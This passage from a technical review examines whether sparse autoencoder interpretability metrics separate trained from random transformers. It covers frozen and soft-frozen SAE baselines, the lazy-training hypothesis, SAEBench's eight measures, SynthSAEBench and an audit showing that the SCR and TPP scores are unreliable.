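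The experiment measures only how easily an SAE can compress the outputs, because their true features are unknown. A random network might make its outputs easier to compress in some other way, such as by making them vary mostly along a few directions. The control also doesn't fit the second explanation well. If layers generally made noise sparser, the control's activations should become easier to reconstruct with depth, but the reconstruction error tended to rise. This is weak evidence, because the control's weights are learned and the error could rise just because the activations get larger. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in real transformers.

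### From the first title to the second

In January 2025, Heap and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They concluded that latents from random and trained models were about equally interpretable, as measured by the automatic scores. The version they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

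The new title is about the metrics instead of the SAEs, and the main claim is narrower. The paper now says that the scores are similar "in many settings", and that a high average does not by itself guarantee that an SAE has found something the model learned. It also says that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers treat the usual scores as "useful but insufficient proxies", routinely compare their results with random models, and develop measures of how abstract latents are.

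The narrower claim fits the evidence better. The entropy results show that SAEs found different things in trained and random models, which a reader of the first title might doubt. Heap and colleagues also point out that an SAE finding single-word latents in a random model may be describing the model correctly, since passing on the identity of each word is one of the few things such a model does.

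### Earlier tests and first reactions

Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a random-weight version of their one-layer transformer in 2023. Many of the latents activated on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a convincing interpretation for them. They concluded that training the transformer gives its activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

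According to Heap and colleagues, the automatic scores also separated the trained and random models in Bricken and colleagues' study. They consider this consistent with their own results, in which small random models scored relatively low. Both studies found many single-token latents in random models, so they agree about what SAEs find there and differ mainly on whether the scores reveal it.

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues attribute this to a difference between language and board games. In text, a concept like "serendipitous" appears rarely and has its own word, so the text is already sparse in a way that matches its meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare and has no symbol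 of its own in the move record.

Part of the difference between the two studies could also come from scoring the SAEs against a known answer. In a board game, researchers can compute the true state of the board and check latents against it. A latent that responds only to a particular symbol in the game record might be easy to label but would carry little information about the position.

The January paper caused some alarm among people who follow interpretability. In a GreaterWrong thread, someone asked how far to revise their opinion of SAEs and compared the result to a well-known study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Most of the replies accepted the result but attributed it to the scoring. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label and that the examples from random models in the paper's appendix were all of this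 kind. Another was willing to bet that latents from random models were much worse than those from real ones. The entropy results support that view, at least for the deeper layers of large models.

One participant was unsurprised for a different reason, believing that SAEs learn features of the data more than features of the model. This objection is more serious, and low scores on random models would not fully answer it. A trained model's activations also carry a lot of information about the text, so an SAE could find a category such as surnames of actresses there even if the model never uses that category in its computation. Entropy can't show whether the model uses the category, because it measures only how a latent's activity is spread over tokens.

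### A measure of the model's computation

Heap's co-authors at the University of Bristol also looked for a measure that depends on what the model computes, not only on what its activations contain. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on the input of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and another on its output. They then calculated how much each active output latent changes when an active input latent changes slightly:

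J_ij = ∂(output latent i) / ∂(input latent j)

With 32 active latents on each side, there are 1,024 such numbers per token. If most are near zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and a person might be able to follow the computation. When the researchers made a larger change, lowering an input latent by 1, J_ij still predicted the size of the output's change almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs.

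Fewer values of J_ij were large in trained models than in models with random weights. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs and much greater when Farnik and colleagues penalized large values of J_ij during training. The penalty barely changed the SAEs' interpretability scores, so those scores also don't show whether the connections between latents are simple enough to follow.

This is better evidence of learned structure than a readable label, because it concerns what the model does with its activations. But the researchers counted the values above fixed thresholds, and these counts depend on scale. If every output latent became twice as strong, every J_ij would double and more would pass the threshold, even though the pattern of connections stayed the same. Their finding that the penalty helped more on trained models is harder to explain by scale alone. They call the result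 preliminary, and the method so far covers only one MLP at a time.

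## SAEs with random parts trained on real models

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reversed Heap and colleagues' experiment by training SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE at, or close to, its random starting values. On several standard measures, the best of these restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones. They should have scored far lower if high scores depend on the directions an SAE learns. The researchers have since revised the paper, and the website of the machine learning conference ICML lists the new version for 2026.

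### Three ways to restrict an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues restricted either the encoder directions, which detect, or the decoder directions, which write to the reconstruction:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | All decoder directions | Encoder directions and thresholds |
| Frozen Encoder | All encoder directions | Thresholds and decoder directions |
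| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Decoder directions, in part | Encoder directions, thresholds, and decoder directions within a limit |

In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so each direction can turn by at most about 37 degrees.

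All three baselines are SAEs with some trained parts. Interpretability scores and sparse probing use only the latents' activity, which depends on the encoder, and two of the baselines have a fully trained encoder. Their latents can therefore learn to detect real patterns, even though their decoder directions are random or partly random. Only the Frozen Encoder tests how well random detectors do, and even there, training sets how strong a signal must be to activate each latent.

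The researchers also tried two kinds of random initialization. The first samples directions uniformly, while the second samples them with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to lie closer to the directions along which activations vary most. The Frozen Decoder did better overall with the second kind, and the other two baselines did better with the first. The main results use the better initialization for each baseline.

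The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers repeated them at layer 19 of the same model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, using the same data in the same order for the restricted and full versions.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Before turning to language models, Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions f₁, f₂, … in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

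x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so they had the right size and sparsity for the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, uneven frequencies |
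|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered three of the 3,200 features but still explained 67% of the variance, which shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well with the wrong directions. TopK recovered the features almost perfectly, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other designs failed because of how they train. The researchers suggest that TopK's simpler way of choosing latents may be more stable here. TopK also recovered features best when they repeated the comparison on *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial features are correlated.

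In the uneven version, the most common features appeared in about one of every 16 activations and the rarest in about one of 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. At the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and lose little accuracy. This is still a problem for anyone hoping to find a rare concept, such as a particular kind of deception.

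In the abstract of the first version, Korznikov and colleagues gave only the 9% figure and wrote that SAEs fail at their core task. In the revised abstract, they specify that three of the four designs recovered 7–9%. They had argued that TopK's success doesn't carry over to real models, because TopK SAEs with frozen parts scored about as well as fully trained ones on Gemma. But similar scores can't show that the trained TopK SAE missed the right features if the standard scores don't measure whether an SAE has found them.

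### Editing a fact about Paris

The four measures that Korznikov and colleagues used on language models are explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For causal editing they used the RAVEL test, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It measures whether someone can change one fact in a model's internal state without changing related facts.

Suppose the model completes "Paris is in" with "France". The experimenter runs the SAE on the activations for "Paris" and for "Tokyo", which gives two lists of latent values. A mask then decides which latents take their value from Tokyo:

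zⱼ = mⱼ × zⱼ(Tokyo) + (1 − mⱼ) × zⱼ(Paris)

Training sets each mⱼ to 0 or 1 to produce the desired edit. The SAE's decoder turns the mixed list back into an activation, and the model continues from there. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language people speak in Paris.

The score is the average of two rates. The cause rate is how often the chosen fact changes, and the isolation rate is how often the other facts stay the same. If the country changes in 80% of cases and the other facts stay the same in 64%, the score is 0.72.

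A score of 0.5 on editing is much worse than it sounds, because an edit that changes nothing also gets 0.5, the average of a cause rate of 0 and an isolation rate of 1. An edit that replaces every fact about Paris with the one for Tokyo gets the same score, with rates of 1 and 0. One Frozen Decoder SAE on Llama scored 0.485 even though it had collapsed during training, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy no better than guessing.

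### Whether the frozen SAEs match

According to the abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from different baselines. The probing score belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the editing score to the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The interpretability score also seems to be the Soft-Frozen Decoder's, which the main text of the first version gives as 0.88. No single baseline came close on every measure, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 show:

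| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing scores are accuracies, so random guessing would score 0.5. With five latents, the fully trained SAE scored 0.349 above guessing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.223 above it, about two thirds as much. On editing, the Frozen Decoder's score of 0.554 is only slightly better than the score for an edit that does nothing.

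The revised paper includes significance tests. For each measure, it compares the fully trained SAE with five restricted versions (the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder with both kinds of random start, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder with one), using two SAE designs at three sites, for a total of 30 comparisons. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing with one latent and 20 on editing. If the restrictions made no difference, we would expect only one or two significant results in 30 at the usual 5% threshold. "Match" therefore fits only the best baseline on each measure, not the baselines as a group, and picking the best of five after seeing the scores gives the baselines an advantage.

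#### Editing

The editing results depend almost entirely on the type of restriction. The Soft-Frozen Decoder was not significantly worse than the fully trained SAE in any of its six comparisons, while the stricter baselines were worse in 20 of 24. The four exceptions were all JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19.

At that layer, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the fully trained ones. On Llama, the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.53. These similar scores mean little, because none of the SAEs did much better than an edit that changes nothing. By those layers, the model may already have copied the country from the word "Paris" to later words, in which case editing "Paris" would come too late.

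At layer 12, fully trained SAEs did make useful edits. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.728 and 0.739 with the two designs, compared with 0.720 and 0.722 for full training. With more active latents per token, it reached 0.78. The Soft-Frozen Decoder therefore did match the trained SAE on this measure at this layer.

#### Probing

The difference between 0.69 and 0.72 on probing is within the test's noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the test on another SAE from layer 12 of the same model and estimated that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. But the fully trained SAE also did poorly at layer 12, so the baselines had little room to score lower. At layer 19, single latents from the trained SAEs reached 0.806 and 0.813, while the best baselines reached 0.758 and 0.736.

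Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' probing scores to the size of the dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and the test uses the one that fits best. This plausibly explains the Frozen Encoder's score, since its detectors are random. Training can shape each of the Frozen Decoder's detectors, so the explanation accounts less well for its higher score.

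#### Interpretability

To measure interpretability, the researchers ran the detection test on 200 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, with GPT-4o mini as both labeller and judge. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored nearly as well as the trained SAE, but only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Random detectors are therefore much harder to label on average, although some are still easy.

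The researchers found that some of the best-scoring latents were for abstract concepts, such as kind words about people, future deadlines and the names of sports teams. A trained language model's activations already contain such concepts, unlike a random transformer's, so even a random direction may pick one up, and a trained encoder can find many more.

### The lazy-training hypothesis

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the most successful baseline on three of the four measures. Korznikov and colleagues designed it to test their suspicion that SAEs undergo "lazy training". In lazy training, which Chizat and colleagues described in 2019, a network greatly reduces its loss while its weights barely move from their starting values. An SAE trained this way would reconstruct activations by combining directions that are still mostly random, without discovering the model's own directions.

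The researchers had noticed that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still very close to where they started. After 10% of training, explained variance had risen to 0.82 and the directions' cosine similarities to their starting points had fallen to around 0.8, which is where the researchers set their limit. The directions were still turning after reconstruction had almost stopped improving, so the first 10% of training can't show where they ended up.

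#### What the limit rules out

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the limit leaves the Soft-Frozen Decoder almost no chance of finding a real feature. For a latent to point exactly along a feature, its random start must already have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that feature. In n dimensions, the chance of this for one random direction is at most

exp(−n × 0.8² / 2)

With n = 2,304, as in Gemma-2-2B, this probability is about 10⁻³²⁰. Even with 73,728 latents, the chance that any of them starts close enough is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The researchers conclude that the Soft-Frozen Decoder must get its scores by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments".

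The calculation is correct, but it covers only exact alignment. A simple counterexample, which does not come from the paper, shows that a latent can still learn a large part of a feature. Let r be the latent's starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length one. Training could turn the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction also has length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with r, which is within the limit, and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions to f would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with it. The difference between r and d is 63% as long as r itself, so the move from r to d is not small either.

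The test with 3,200 features required a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the latent d would not count as recovering f. To reach 0.8 within the limit, a latent would have to start with a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 with f, which is also practically impossible. The limit therefore rules out full recovery of a typical feature but not partial learning. Because the encoder is unrestricted, the latent could detect f perfectly even if its decoder writes only part of f.

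The researchers' results suggest that the learned part matters. The Soft-Frozen Decoder differs from the Frozen Decoder only in that its decoder directions can turn by up to 37 degrees. With evenly drawn random starts and the BatchTopK design at layer 12, this freedom raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.785 and the editing score from 0.562 to 0.728. The score for probing with one latent hardly changed, as we would expect, since that test doesn't use the decoder. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's success at editing is thus mostly due to what its decoder learned. That success is therefore poor evidence that random directions are good enough, though it doesn't prove that the decoder learned real features.

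#### Groups of latents

Several latents could also share a feature. If four of them write 0.8r + 0.6f, each with its own random r, the random parts partly cancel, and the sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with f. Korznikov and colleagues reply that groups of latents do no better.

Their probing results make this answer less favorable to them than it sounds. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the best baseline widened in five of the six combinations of site and design when the probes used five latents instead of one. At layer 12, it grew from 0.029 to 0.052 for BatchTopK and from 0.002 to 0.053 for JumpReLU. A figure caption in the revised paper also describes larger gaps with five latents. The baselines therefore show no sign of catching up when latents work together, but the trained SAEs are also clearly better on a test that allows groups.

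Probing can't test whether decoder directions add up in this way, because it uses only the encoder. Editing tests this more directly, since the mask can select many latents at once. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did as well as the trained SAE on that test.

#### SAEs trained from different random starts

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but other studies offer an indirect test of lazy training. Researchers train several SAEs on the same activations, each from a different random start (called a seed), and count how many directions the SAEs share. If every direction kept a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start, directions from two SAEs could match only in their learned parts. Even latents that had learned the same feature would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Closer matches would show that the directions had moved further from their starts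 than the Soft-Frozen Decoder allows.

Reported rates of such matches vary widely. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two SAEs with 512 latents shared 91.8% of their directions, but the share fell to 54.5% with 32,768 latents. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents had a unique match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two studies used different SAEs and matching methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A low share also doesn't prove that training was lazy, since two SAEs could both move far from their starting points and learn to break down the same activations differently.

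Training length may explain part of the disagreement. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while SAEs trained from different seeds matched each other little more than random dictionaries would. This resembles what Korznikov and colleagues saw early in training. Longer training made the decoders more similar, although the latents' activations were slower to converge across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the share of latents that reappeared across seeds also kept rising with more training, but at a slowing rate, and some latents remained unstable.

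On artificial data, researchers can check directly whether training brings a dictionary closer to the true features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used a trained TopK SAE's decoder as the starting point for another method of finding features. The decoder started with a score of 0.87 for recovering the true features, compared with 0.30 for a random dictionary. The random dictionary needed about 50 rounds of further training to catch up. The advantage was smaller for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

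These results suggest that lazy training describes the early stage reasonably well, and perhaps many latents in very large dictionaries, but not SAEs in general. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma had more than twice as many latents as the largest in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, so they may have stayed closer to their initial weights than most SAEs do.

### A narrower claim in the revision

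In the first version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that "SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In a summary on Hugging Face, they wrote that SAEs were "barely better than random baselines". They dropped the earlier conclusion about SAEs from the revised abstract and now conclude that current measures are not enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Heap and colleagues similarly narrowed their claim between the two versions of their paper.

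The first version had already described the work as a contribution to better evaluation and "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The experiments support this narrower claim. An SAE with heavily restricted decoder directions can get nearly the same interpretability and editing scores as an ordinary one, so those scores don't show whether an SAE has found the model's features. The Soft-Frozen Decoder may itself have learned parts of those features.

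In the revised paper, Korznikov and colleagues recommend testing a new SAE design by training all three baselines alongside it on the same data, scoring them all on whatever measures the designers use as evidence of meaningful features, and repeating with several seeds where possible. Training one SAE took them about 12 hours on a single GPU. They advise researchers to look at the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each measure separately instead of giving the SAE a single pass or fail, but they don't specify how large the gap should be.

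## Benchmarks for SAEs and how reliable they are

By the time Korznikov and colleagues tested their partly random SAEs, researchers had proposed broader tests to replace reconstruction and sparsity scores. The most widely used is SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight measures.

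### What SAEBench measures

The eight measures are loss recovered, auto-interpretability, sparse probing, the RAVEL editing test, feature absorption, unlearning, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

To measure absorption, Karvonen and colleagues train a probe for each first letter of a word and calculate how much of the letter's direction comes from the wrong latents, such as those for specific words:

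absorption = A / (A + M)

Here M is the contribution of the main latents for the letter and A is the contribution of all the others. If M is 1 and A is 3, the absorption score is 0.75.

The unlearning test selects latents that activate on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, provided the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.

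SCR automates SHIFT, the technique that Marks, Rager and colleagues used to remove gender bias from a classifier of professions. A probe for gender, instead of a person, picks the latents to set to zero, and the score depends on the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies:

SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_unbiased − A_before)

A_unbiased is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, and that classifier reaches 95%, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 14/35 = 0.4.

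TPP applies a similar idea to several classes at once. It removes the latents most relevant to one profession, such as dentist, and compares the drop in the dentist classifier's accuracy with the average drop for the other classifiers. If the dentist classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18.

Karvonen and colleagues set latents to zero in SCR and TPP because steering is a weaker test. Amplifying a few latents can change a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over many, but removing the concept completely requires finding all the latents that carry it.

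### What SAEBench found

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at the usual levels of sparsity, but they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. A researcher who compared only reconstruction at a given L0 would have rejected the design that did best on most of the other measures.

Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but worsened absorption for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. They also lowered SCR scores for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs split concepts into narrower latents, while a Matryoshka SAE has to keep some general ones. No single L0 suited every measure, so they recommend between 50 and 150 as a compromise. They decline to combine the eight measures into one score because any weighting would be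 arbitrary.

These results compare SAEs mainly with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of the tasks. They include principal component analysis (PCA) in all their charts, treating each main direction of variation as a latent, and give further reference points for some measures:

| Measure | Further reference point |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model with its original activations |
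| Auto-interpretability | Neurons and single entries of the activation vector |
| Sparse probing | Single entries of the activation vector (accuracy 0.65) |
| RAVEL | An editing method trained with supervision (score 0.87) |
| SCR | A classifier trained on the intended concept |
| Absorption, unlearning, TPP | None |

The SAEs clearly beat single entries and neurons, but these are weak rivals. The supervised editing method is a much stronger one.

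Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the comparison between trained and random models, using Pythia-1B. SAEs from the trained model had only slightly higher interpretability scores, but they did much better on sparse probing and SCR. Ordinary probes also reached 94% accuracy on the trained model's activations and 84% on the random model's, so some of that advantage comes from the models themselves. TPP scores were higher for the random model, but Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the random model's classifiers were less accurate to begin with.

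### Dictionaries built from known concepts

Researchers can make a stricter comparison on a task they already understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses which name is repeated, which is not, and which comes first.

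Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one direction for every value of these three attributes. The direction for value v of an attribute is

u_v = (mean activation on prompts with value v) − (mean activation on all prompts)

To change Mary to Anna in an activation a, they compute

a − u_Mary + u_Anna

Suppose u_Mary is (2, 0), u_Anna is (0, 3) and the activation is (3.2, 0.9). Subtracting u_Mary and adding u_Anna gives (1.2, 3.9), and everything else the activation encodes is unchanged. More than 80% of the time, the model made the same prediction after such an edit as it did when its activation was replaced with one from a real sentence about Anna. The supervised dictionary therefore shows how much control a good dictionary can give on this task.

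To edit an activation with an SAE, Makelov and colleagues searched for the few latents whose removal or addition brought it closest to the target. The search ignores labels, so an SAE that divides the task into unexpected concepts can still do well. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could change the order of the names, but had little success changing the names themselves, even with six latents. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more latents. They also tested SAEs with frozen random decoders, long before Korznikov and colleagues did. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, but about as well as those trained on general text.

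The conclusion changed with better-tuned SAEs. The follow-up post *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* explains that the SAEs in the first version had not been optimized much. After a more thorough search, SAEs trained on the task's sentences came close to the supervised dictionary. The abstract of the ICLR 2025 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* describes newer designs, including TopK, as competitive with supervised features. Kantamneni and colleagues' result had also depended on how much work went into each method, since an SAE's advantage disappeared when they improved the baselines. Sparsity and loss recovered also correlated with the quality of the edits, so these older measures were informative on this task.

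Researchers can also use known concepts to find out why an SAE misses something. One part of GPT-2 Small used both names, but the SAEs learned latents for many values of one name and few values of the other, which had slightly weaker directions. When Makelov and colleagues artificially weakened the stronger name's directions, latents for the other name began to appear. This method only works when researchers can list the concepts that matter, which they can do for very few tasks.

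### Artificial data with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, uses artificial activations, so the correct answer for every feature is known. Its standard version has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. It adds two kinds of structure that real concepts probably have, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' test treated its 3,200 features as independent.

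One is hierarchy. Most of the features belong to 128 trees, and a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, just as nothing is both a dog and a bird.

The other is correlation. For each activation, the program draws a list of random numbers g that tend to rise and fall together, and switches on feature i if

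gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the feature's intended frequency and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A feature with a frequency of 2.5% needs a value above 1.96. Two features whose numbers are correlated will often exceed their thresholds together.

Two scores then compare an SAE with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total cosine similarity of their directions is as high as possible, and reports the average. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with two features, and latent B has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 with the same two. Pairing A with the first feature and B with the second gives an average of 0.6, but the opposite pairing gives 0.8, which is the MCC. The F1 score measures whether each latent is active on the same inputs as the feature that fits it best.

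Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents by both scores, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, which gave them the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed better but their latents got worse, apparently because the SAEs were exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

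Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. Every feature in it is a linear direction, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence that a design will succeed there, because some real concepts may not be single directions. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, and real activations may have structure that no one has thought to include.

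Imperfect scores are also hard to interpret, because they come partly from the size of the SAEs and not only from how they are built and trained. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so it can't represent them all, and training encourages it to mix several in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic, since SAEs for language models are probably too small as well.

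### How much a score changes when nothing else does

In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, published an audit of it. He tested sparse probing, SCR, TPP, auto-interpretability, RAVEL, and a newer probing measure that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

He first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. He changed only the test's random seed between runs, so any difference between the scores was noise.

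| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
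| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. Since five runs give only a rough estimate of s, Chanin multiplies by 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96:

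minimum difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one latent, Chanin's threshold is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of about 0.03 on this measure between a fully trained SAE and one with a frozen decoder. By that threshold, a single pair of scores this close can't show which SAE is better.

However, the two studies used different SAEs, and the noise varies between SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more SAEs and found standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.006, which imply thresholds of 0.012 to 0.024. A gap of 0.03 would be reliable by any of these thresholds. The SAE with the 0.035 threshold is the closest match in size and comes from the same layer, but the frozen SAE's apparent tie could still be a small real deficit, as the significance tests of Korznikov and colleagues also suggest.

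Averaging several runs reduces the noise. With three runs per SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.27s, or 0.02 for one-latent probing. The paper gives 1.6s, which would be right if s were known exactly. Rerunning the test can't remove the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds, which Chanin examined separately.

### Scores that fall as training continues

A measure of SAE quality should normally rise during training. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, auto-interpretability and the main RAVEL score improved, but SCR and TPP often did not.

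With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs as training continued. TPP rose with 10 or fewer latents removed and fell with 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 latents removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting. The steeper of the two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the rest of the run after the first 100 million tokens, which is well above the noise threshold for SCR in the table. SCR also fell for these SAEs with 20 latents removed, the setting Karvonen and colleagues had focused on.

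A falling score may be correct. If training splits a concept among more latents, removing a fixed number of them will remove less of the concept, so SCR should fall. To find out whether the scores were misleading, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could calculate.

### Checking the scores against known features

He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* and built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for that data. One probing task is to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. He also included a perfect SAE whose latents were the true features. He couldn't test auto-interpretability and RAVEL this way because they need real text or a real language model.

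The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the 35 SAEs matched their ranking by MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Measure | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features (1, 4 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

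Sparse probing tracked the SAEs' true quality reasonably well. TPP with 10 latents had no relation to it, and SCR with 500 latents gave worse SAEs higher scores. SCR's results with 10 latents look acceptable, except that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. A legitimate penalty for split concepts can't explain this, because the perfect SAE has one latent for each feature it covers. Chanin advises researchers to stop using TPP and SCR.

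This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench measures on which they scored highest. Their lead on *SynthSAEBench* doesn't depend on either metric.

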